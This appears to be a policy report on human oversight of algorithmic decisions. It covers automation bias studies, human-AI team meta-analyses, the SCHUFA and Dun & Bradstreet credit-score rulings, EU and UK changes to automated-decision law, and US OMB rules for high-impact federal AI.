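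The reviewers may have understood the bias and accepted it. They earned money for picking good performers, and in interviews participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Reviewers can therefore know enough to correct a bias but have no reason to do so.

A Danish field study gives a more hopeful result. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, a recruitment company where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine this list or skip it and search for themselves. The researchers divided the share of women whom recruiters contacted by the share of men, so 1 would mean equal treatment by this measure:

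| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, without review | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who examined the list | 0.85 |
| – those they chose from the list | 0.79 |
| – those they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose a more balanced group from the AI's list than its top recommendations, and their own searches improved the balance further. But recruiters decided which vacancies to use the AI for, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from differences between the vacancies. The measure also compares women with men across the whole database, including people unsuited to the job, so a search for bricklayers could look biased merely because few women are bricklayers.

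Different working conditions may explain why these recruiters corrected the AI when the American participants did not. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender. Its recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs for each vacancy and usually had to find candidates of their own. The American participants had four minutes to review five CVs and a recommendation.

### People and AI together in other fields

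Automation bias also affects decisions that have a right answer. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though they may still have made fewer errors than they would have without the AI.

To find out whether people and AI do better together, researchers have to compare the combination with each alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that made both comparisons. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

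Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images:

| Human and AI together, compared with | Experiments from 2020–2023 | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

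The 95% confidence intervals for the lower row are −0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18, so both analyses find a loss. AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would on average have done better using only the stronger of the two. AI agents did nearly all the work of the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Both analyses may slightly overstate the loss, because the higher scorer in a small experiment has often been lucky.

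In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one study, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
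| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overturns. Then

accuracy with review = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

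Review improves on the AI alone only if

c ÷ o > a ÷ (1 − a)

If an AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a right one to avoid lowering overall accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she must be at least 19 times as likely. A reviewer who used to improve accuracy can therefore start to reduce it after the AI is upgraded, even though her skill hasn't changed.

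### When the AI is far more accurate than the reviewer

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that diagnoses patients step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

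The physicians worked alone, so the study did not measure what they would add as reviewers, but the formula gives a rough idea. Of 100 hard cases, the system gets 17 wrong. Suppose a physician corrects 36% of those, or about six. This is a generous assumption, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for her too. Her review then lowers overall accuracy if she overturns more than about 7% of the system's 83 correct diagnoses. If she replaced every diagnosis with her own, accuracy would fall to 36%.

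An experiment with an older model suggests that doctors can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

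This is a strong argument against asking a generalist to approve every diagnosis by such a system, but a weaker one for removing doctors. The system was compared with generalists, whereas a hospital would normally send its hardest cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study was still to come. A patient may forget to mention a symptom, or a laboratory may mix up two samples. A doctor who examines the patient can catch such errors even if she is much worse than the system at diagnosing from a written case.

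It may therefore be better for the doctor and the system to do different work. In their newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though this was an exploratory comparison between studies. A doctor could check the facts given to the system, discuss the treatment with the patient, and investigate only diagnoses that would lead to dangerous treatment.

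### Green's argument against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that, given reviewers' weaknesses, requiring human oversight can make matters worse.

Under the policies Green examines, a government may use an algorithm in serious decisions as long as an official oversees it. This oversight justifies the algorithm only if the official can find and correct its mistakes. Review may also show respect for the applicant, but it shows little if the official approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

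Green then argues from experiments that people cannot do this job reliably. He says they accept wrong outputs, overturn right ones and add biases of their own. The Washington and European experiments support the first and third points, and the Microsoft figures make the second a serious concern. The Danish recruiters are evidence against him, as are the experiments in which people performed better than the AI. So his claim is too strong as a general rule, but it holds for many arrangements that organisations actually use, and nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

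Green adds that if oversight does not work, requiring it mainly makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. *Humanwashing* quotes Green's claim that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". This is hard to test because it depends on what agencies would do without the requirement. Some might drop the algorithm, but others might run it with nobody checking. In Michigan, fraud accusations were wrong far more often without human review than with it, so even poor review may prevent some harm.

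Finally, Green argues that when a decision goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who approved it, and the official can blame the software. A law could instead make the agency responsible whatever the official did. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is difficult to prove the software swayed an official, partly because there may be no agreed answer to compare the decision with. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. This supports Green, because a rule that depends on the quality of oversight is hard to enforce afterwards.

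Green wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and to submit this case to public review. He does not conclude that governments should run algorithms without people. The best objection to his standard is that existing human processes rarely meet it. Amsterdam abandoned its biased model and returned to caseworkers who were also biased. A fairer standard would require evidence that the algorithm and its reviewers together do better than the process they replace. Green's objection to untested oversight would still apply.

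### What helps reviewers find wrong outputs

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, including making them wait for the AI's suggestion. Participants had to replace ingredients to make meals healthier. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply given an explanation, but they still accepted some. Participants disliked the most effective designs the most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

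Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer take as long as they would without AI, so an organisation loses much of the time it hoped to save. It could use this method for a sample of cases, or for those where an error would do the most damage. It also needs a rule for when the reviewer and the AI disagree, because if reviewers just keep their first answer, a more accurate AI won't improve their decisions.

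Explanations have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to the combined result. In the newer analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People may not have found more errors, though, since an explanation can raise the average score just by persuading them to accept right answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The experiment with clinicians choosing antidepressants also suggests this.

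An explanation probably helps most when checking it is easier than solving the case. Wilson and colleagues cite research finding that explanations are more valuable on difficult tasks. Suppose the housing agency's software flags a claim and gives the reason as "income: high risk". That gives the caseworker almost nothing to check. If the reason given is that a payslip dated 3 March shows €400 the applicant did not declare, she can open the payslip and check. Even then, she will not discover a fact that the software missed. Explanations of single cases are also a poor way to find bias, because each rejection can have a sensible reason even if the software applies that reason mostly to one group.

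Warnings look weak on present evidence. The European professionals followed the generic AI despite being told it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone who used it received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed it even more often without one. In the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment tested neither idea, though performance data could at least show a recruiter the pattern in 300 of her own decisions.

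Planted errors can train reviewers as well as measure them. Reviewers who rarely see errors stop expecting them. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people searching images missed far more targets when only 1–2% of the images contained one than when half did. Several attempts to correct this failed, but brief retraining with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept people alert for a time after targets became rare again.

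This was visual search, so the result may not fully apply to reading files, but errors can be similarly rare there. A caseworker who reviews 40 outputs a day from software that is wrong 1% of the time encounters an error about every two and a half days. Planting two more errors a day would make them six times as frequent. The caseworker should learn the answer soon after deciding each planted case, and the agency must remove these cases before they affect anyone.

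### Loss of skill

All these remedies assume that the reviewer can do the work herself, but regular use of AI may erode that ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that points out suspicious growths during these examinations.

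The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss grows or fades.

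There is still little other evidence on skill. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects people's ability to learn or keep skills, since most experiments measure performance only while people are using the system. A hospital that always has the AI available might accept some loss of skill if its doctors find more adenomas with the AI than they did before. But it would then depend more on the AI, and its doctors would be less able to notice when an update or a new camera made the AI worse.

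A test of reviewers when a system is introduced can therefore overstate how well they will do two years later. An organisation can repeat the planted errors every few months and compare the catch rates. It can also have reviewers decide some cases without AI, for practice and to measure their skill. If patients examined without AI are more likely to have a growth missed, doctors might do better to practise on recorded examinations. New staff need particular attention because a person who has always worked with the AI may never acquire the skill.

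## Credit scores before the European Court of Justice

Under European data protection law, a person can claim human review as a right without first showing that the software was wrong. Two disputes about credit scores have largely settled when that right applies and what explanation comes with it.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others who share her characteristics, assumes she will behave as they did, and supplies the resulting probability, or score, to lenders and other businesses. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong.

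SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its method. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

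SCHUFA's position would have left OQ without an explanation from anyone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to information about the logic of an automated decision. If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed her this information, and the lender could not have supplied it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

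In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. A court could therefore rule differently on a scoring company whose customers give its scores little weight.

### What Article 22 covers

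OQ's case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which the CJEU had never interpreted, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The article gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has serious effects. The CJEU read this as a ban that has three conditions and applies even if the person never invokes it.

There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its examples include automatically refusing an online credit application. The judges thought the word broad enough to include calculating a probability.

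Article 22 also requires the decision to be solely automated. On this point, the judges considered only how SCHUFA produced the score, which its software did automatically. They considered what the bank's staff did with the score afterwards only to judge how strongly the bank relied on it. A bank therefore cannot take a decisive score outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal.

Finally, the decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a "similarly significant" way. Ending someone's welfare benefit has a legal effect. Refusing someone a loan may not change her legal rights, but it can affect her life just as much.

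The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Even under an exception, she must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The human can intervene after the refusal, so a company using an exception can refuse her automatically and involve a human only if she asks.

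The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, as well as offer the chance of human review. A government therefore cannot use human review as a substitute for testing.

SCHUFA now needed an exception. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid one, because the law regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, as the law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) explains.

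### When a score decides

Suppose a bank clerk opens every application but refuses everyone whose score is below the pass mark. Under the SCHUFA ruling, producing the score is the automated decision, even with the clerk involved. But the match between his decisions and the scores does not prove that he is following the scores. He might refuse the same people without seeing their scores, because their files show the unpaid debts that lowered those scores.

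The bank could measure how much the score affects its clerks' decisions by giving them 200 old applications with invented scores, half low and half high, assigned at random. If the clerks refused 95% of the applications with low scores and 15% of those with high scores, the score would be determining the outcome in most cases. If they refused 50% and 45%, it would have little effect.

At another bank, the clerk considers the score together with payslips, bank statements and a conversation with the applicant, and lends to 40 of every 100 people with low scores. The score probably does not play the "determining role" that the CJEU described. But if all 40 are existing customers, a low score still means refusal for everyone else. The judges set no percentage, so a bank that lends to ten of every 100 people with low scores cannot be sure whether the score plays a determining role.

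A score may also be used only to set the order in which staff read applications. If a clerk decides every loan application within two days and never sees the score, being last in the queue has little effect. But suppose the housing agency has 50 emergency flats and 400 applicants, and its staff read files in order of score until the flats run out. Applicants near the end of the queue get no flat, and nobody reads their files. The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment seems to apply here, even though that case was not about queues, because a low score would nearly always mean a refusal.

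### The explanation a person is owed

The second dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The credit agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

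In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had explained too little. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts equal weight, which did not let her understand her score. Its account also appeared to be untrue, because the information it gave her suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

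That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough. The agency had told CK nothing more, so she sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her own data, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The agency would also have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this.

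In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that CK, the woman it scored, can understand which of her data it used and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and the agency cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

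A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance for every case.

The agency can therefore no longer decide for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid, but a person may still have to wait years to benefit. CK won her first ruling in October 2019 and was still in court over the same explanation in February 2025.

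### Three explanations of one refusal

An explanation can describe the whole model, the reasons for one outcome, or what would have changed that outcome. Suppose Anna applies for a loan, and the lender approves anyone with at least 520 points:

| Input | Rule | Anna's data | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Same for everyone | – | 560 |
| Age of oldest account | +4 a year | 10 years | +40 |
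| Missed payments in the past two years | −50 each | 1 | −50 |
| Share of credit card limit in use | −1 per percentage point | 70% | −70 |
| At least three years at the same address | +60 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **520 needed** | | **480** |

The lender could explain the whole model by giving Anna the list of rules. But real models can have hundreds of inputs that affect one another, so the lender would have to summarise. It might say that missed payments have little influence on its scores overall. This could be true because few applicants have missed a payment, but it would mislead Anna, who lost 50 points for missing one.

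The lender could explain the outcome by telling Anna which factor lost her the most points, but the answer depends on the comparison. Measured from zero, her biggest loss is the 70 points for using so much of her card limit. But suppose the lender compares her with a typical applicant who has an account of the same age, has missed no payments, uses 60% of the limit and has lived at the same address for at least three years. That applicant scores 600, which is 120 points more than Anna. Of those 120 points, 60 come from Anna's address, 50 from the missed payment and only 10 from the card. The lender could therefore truthfully name either the card or the address as the main reason.

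To explain what would have changed the outcome, the lender could tell Anna that she would have reached 520 points by using only 30% of her card limit. This is useful if she can afford to repay that much. But she would also have passed with 530 points if she had not missed the payment, or with at least 540 if she had lived at her address for three years, and the lender chooses which of the three changes to mention.

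That choice could hide an error. Suppose Anna paid on time but her bank recorded the payment wrongly. If the lender mentions only the card, she may spend months paying off debt when she could have corrected the record. Even then, she might not get a loan, because the lender may have raised its pass mark or replaced the model.

The safest explanation for Anna would therefore list all the data that affected her score and how much changing each item would have changed it. She could then spot the false missed payment. She still could not tell whether the address rule predicts repayment, or whether it wrongly excludes immigrants more often than others because they are less likely to have spent three years at one address. Answering those questions would require repayment outcomes for many borrowers and a subgroup analysis.

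### The rules in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would allow a company to make a solely automated decision if one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The new wording might change little at first, since the list of exceptions would stay much the same. But judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

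The proposal would also change when automation counts as "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading of current law, a bank that could employ loan officers does not need to let software decide. The Commission would let the bank rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. For loans, this may matter more than the change from a ban to a permission.

Member state governments negotiate such laws through the Council of the EU. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that they had dropped the new structure. In April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) proposed keeping the prohibition but also the looser meaning of "necessary". The explanatory part of the Council's May draft (2026) states that a company may automate a decision even if a person could make it, but should use the least intrusive automated method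 if several work equally well.

The governments agreed their final position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once it has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). That may take time, since *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules. Until the two sides agree on a new law, the present Article 22 and both court rulings continue to apply, alongside the separate oversight rules in the EU's AI Act.

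The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Article 22's ban in British law with rules that let companies make most serious decisions by software alone. Companies must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender can therefore refuse Anna automatically without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, as long as it offers her these safeguards.

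A British lender could not avoid these duties by having a clerk who follows every score, because his involvement would not be meaningful under the regulator's draft guidance. It is less clear whether a British scoring agency takes a decision when it produces a score. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but they do not have to follow it because it came after the UK left the EU.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

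Some people believe that a person should make serious decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) argue that human dignity, which they think no calculation can capture, requires limits on automation. They want to prohibit some high-stakes uses even if the person affected has nominally consented.

The argument from dignity applies easily to credit scores. Anna's score summarizes what other people with similar files did. Refusing her a loan on that basis treats her as a member of a group, though she may behave differently from the rest of it. On this view, she is entitled to have someone consider her as an individual, even if automated scoring makes fewer errors.

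But a loan officer also relies on what other borrowers did, because nobody can observe whether Anna will repay. If he refuses her after 30 seconds, that is hardly more respectful than a refusal by software. Accuracy also matters to applicants. Suppose software wrongly refuses 20 of every 1,000 applicants who would repay, and loan officers wrongly refuse 60. Insisting on loan officers would then deny loans to 40 more of them, and it is hard to see how that respects their dignity.

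Another argument for human review is that someone should have to answer for a refusal. A person can give reasons, apologise and lose her job in a sense that software cannot. However, the law can hold a company responsible without requiring an employee to decide each case. SCHUFA and OQ's lender both had employees, and OQ still could not get an explanation. The court helped her by placing a duty on the company that produced the score. Green argues that adding an official to a government algorithm's decisions can even make it easier for everyone to blame someone else.

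The chance to be heard is a stronger reason. Suppose Anna missed the payment because she was in hospital. The scoring model has no input for that, but a loan officer can listen to her and decide that the missed payment is weak evidence of whether she will repay. This is partly an argument about accuracy, because the officer has learned something relevant. But many people would want to put their case to someone who could change the decision even if the result stayed the same, because they would then have taken part in a decision about their own lives.

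A language model could also read Anna's letter about the hospital and take it into account. It might even read more carefully than a tired official. That may be enough if a hearing is only meant to gather facts, but not if it is meant to have another member of society acknowledge her situation. People disagree about which purpose matters more, and testing the software cannot settle that disagreement.

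The last objection is that human reasons are opaque too. A loan officer who dislikes Anna's accent may sincerely believe that he refused her because of her income. Crootof and colleagues reply that societies know how to question human decision-makers, but this is only partly convincing. A lawyer can cross-examine the officer but cannot rerun his decision with Anna's accent changed, whereas someone testing software can change one fact and repeat the decision a thousand times. So opacity is a better reason to require records and tests for both human and automated decisions than to insist that a human decide.

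These arguments give stronger support to a right to reach a person who can change the outcome than to a rule that a person must make every decision. What the right should include depends on the stakes. For a €10 phone contract, a quick review on request seems enough. But a decision to take a child away from her parents also passes judgement on them, and few people would accept that from software, whatever its error rate.

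Hearings on request take little staff time mainly because few people ask for them. If a lender refuses 10,000 people a year and 5% of them want a 20-minute conversation, its staff need 167 hours a year. If everyone wanted one, they would need 3,333 hours, or about two and a half full-time employees, assuming the same working hours as for the insurance reviewers earlier. As with insurance appeals, some of the people with the best cases may never ask. The lender could reach more of them by printing a direct phone number and the data behind the score in every refusal letter.

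## Government lists of decisions that need human oversight

Many people with a right to human review never ask for it, so governments have also listed uses of AI that an organisation must test and supervise even if nobody complains. The US federal government has such a list for its own agencies. The agencies publish inventories of their AI, so outsiders can partly check whether they follow the list.

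The list comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies inside the federal government. Its 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), replaced one from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) find the continuity between the two more striking than the differences. Both memoranda require agencies to follow minimum practices for risky AI or stop using it. The Trump administration made bias a lower priority and removed election systems and many educational uses from the list.

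### Which uses count as high-impact

OMB calls AI *high-impact* if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Examples include effects on privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, work or government services.

A use can stay in this category even if a person is involved. If the housing agency stops a payment because software flagged the claim, the flag is a principal basis for the decision, even if a caseworker signs it. But if the software only collects the applicant's payslips, and the caseworker finds undeclared income in them, the software's output probably isn't a principal basis. OMB does not define "principal basis", and many real tools fall between these two examples.

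OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Examples of presumed high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Rights | Identifying suspects, predicting crime, assessing asylum seekers, limiting protected speech, translating interviews that inform a decision |
| Finances | Deciding on benefits, loans and public housing, detecting benefit fraud, setting penalties, hiring and dismissing federal staff |
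| Health and safety | Diagnosing and treating patients, running emergency services, controlling vehicles and robots, handling dangerous chemicals |

An agency can decide that a tool in one of these categories is not high-impact. An official must then explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

The rules also have gaps. Even a very simple model counts as AI if it learns from data, but software that follows only rules written by people does not, so a federal version of Cigna's PxDx, which the company describes as plain code matching, would probably be exempt. M-25-21 does not bind state agencies, so it would not have covered Michigan's MIDAS, and it gives members of the public no rights they could enforce in court.

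### The seven required practices

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply seven practices to each high-impact use or safely discontinue it. They must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer a remedy or appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public.

OMB requires testing and plans for reducing risk that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". The housing agency's random sample of 1,000 reinvestigated claims would probably meet this requirement. But OMB sets no sample size or maximum error rate, so an agency could declare success after finding no errors in 50 claims, even though the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

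Vendors often refuse to reveal their models or training data. OMB suggests two other ways to test in that case. The agency can query the system and observe its outputs, or it can give the vendor test cases and obtain the results. If the housing agency gives the vendor test cases, it should withhold the investigators' findings. To keep the test independent, it should also use claims it received after the vendor finished the model.

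Querying the system directly is safer, because the vendor does not handle the results. It also lets the agency change one fact at a time. Staff could submit 500 claims, then submit them again with a different country of birth. If 30 results change, country of birth affects the result in 6% of cases, provided that the results stay the same when staff resubmit the claims unchanged. The agency can measure the errors that matter to applicants without knowing how the model works, though another input, such as a postcode, may stand in for country of birth.

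The impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process, a test close to the fairer standard suggested earlier in reply to Green. It also covers data quality, costs, privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The signature makes it harder to shift blame later, but a reviewer from the same agency may be reluctant to stop a project that its leaders want.

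After deployment, the agency must keep testing and have people periodically review the system, where feasible. It must look for changes in the AI, the data and the conditions of use. Operators need regular training, specific to the system, in how to interpret its output.

OMB requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but it does not require a person to approve every decision. It gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Suppose AI closes a gas valve in a federal building when it detects a leak, and waiting for approval could cause an explosion. The agency must still decide who oversees the system and who is accountable for it. It might have an engineer test the valve every month and investigate each time it closes.

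That example does not justify stopping a benefit automatically, since payments can usually continue for two days while a caseworker reads the file. M-25-21 lets the agency decide whether suitable oversight means approving decisions beforehand or checking them afterwards.

People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can adapt an existing appeals process, and should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on the person appealing. But the seven practices do not include telling people that AI played a part, so they may not know there is anything to question. The practices also do not delay the decision until someone has heard the appeal. In Michigan, people could lose wages before they had seen the accusation. The housing agency could improve on this by mailing a letter with the evidence and continuing to pay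 until the time for appeal has passed.

### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt in and out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a small trial, because some problems appear only in use. But OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. Amsterdam's live test of Smart Check on nearly 1,600 applications might have qualified, even though its investigations had real consequences.

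The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

### What agencies did by the deadline

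In April 2026 OMB published an inventory of 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase since 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70%, which implies a higher count for 2024. Part of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it added research projects.

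About 12% of the listed uses, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Agencies exempted another 110 that were presumed to be high-impact. Many said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow".

FedScoop also asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The results, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, were mixed:

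| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on all the practices for 90 deployed uses, and withdrew or retired four others |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any use that failed the standards |
| NASA | Had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and listed no appeal process for the other two |
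| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Published no update |

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy reported one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently did not need a waiver. Agencies may have little reason to seek waivers when they can reclassify a tool instead. Reclassification removes all seven duties and does not have to be renewed every year.

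Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes that reduced the department's duties. Its border agency reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted its description of the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool for reading licence plates back to "pilot", though it had been operational since September 2025.

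ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One screened job applicants' CVs. The other, Hurricane Score, had since 2019 rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while the government processed their cases. The deadline may have prompted ICE to retire them, but the department did not explain its decisions. The department also reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact.

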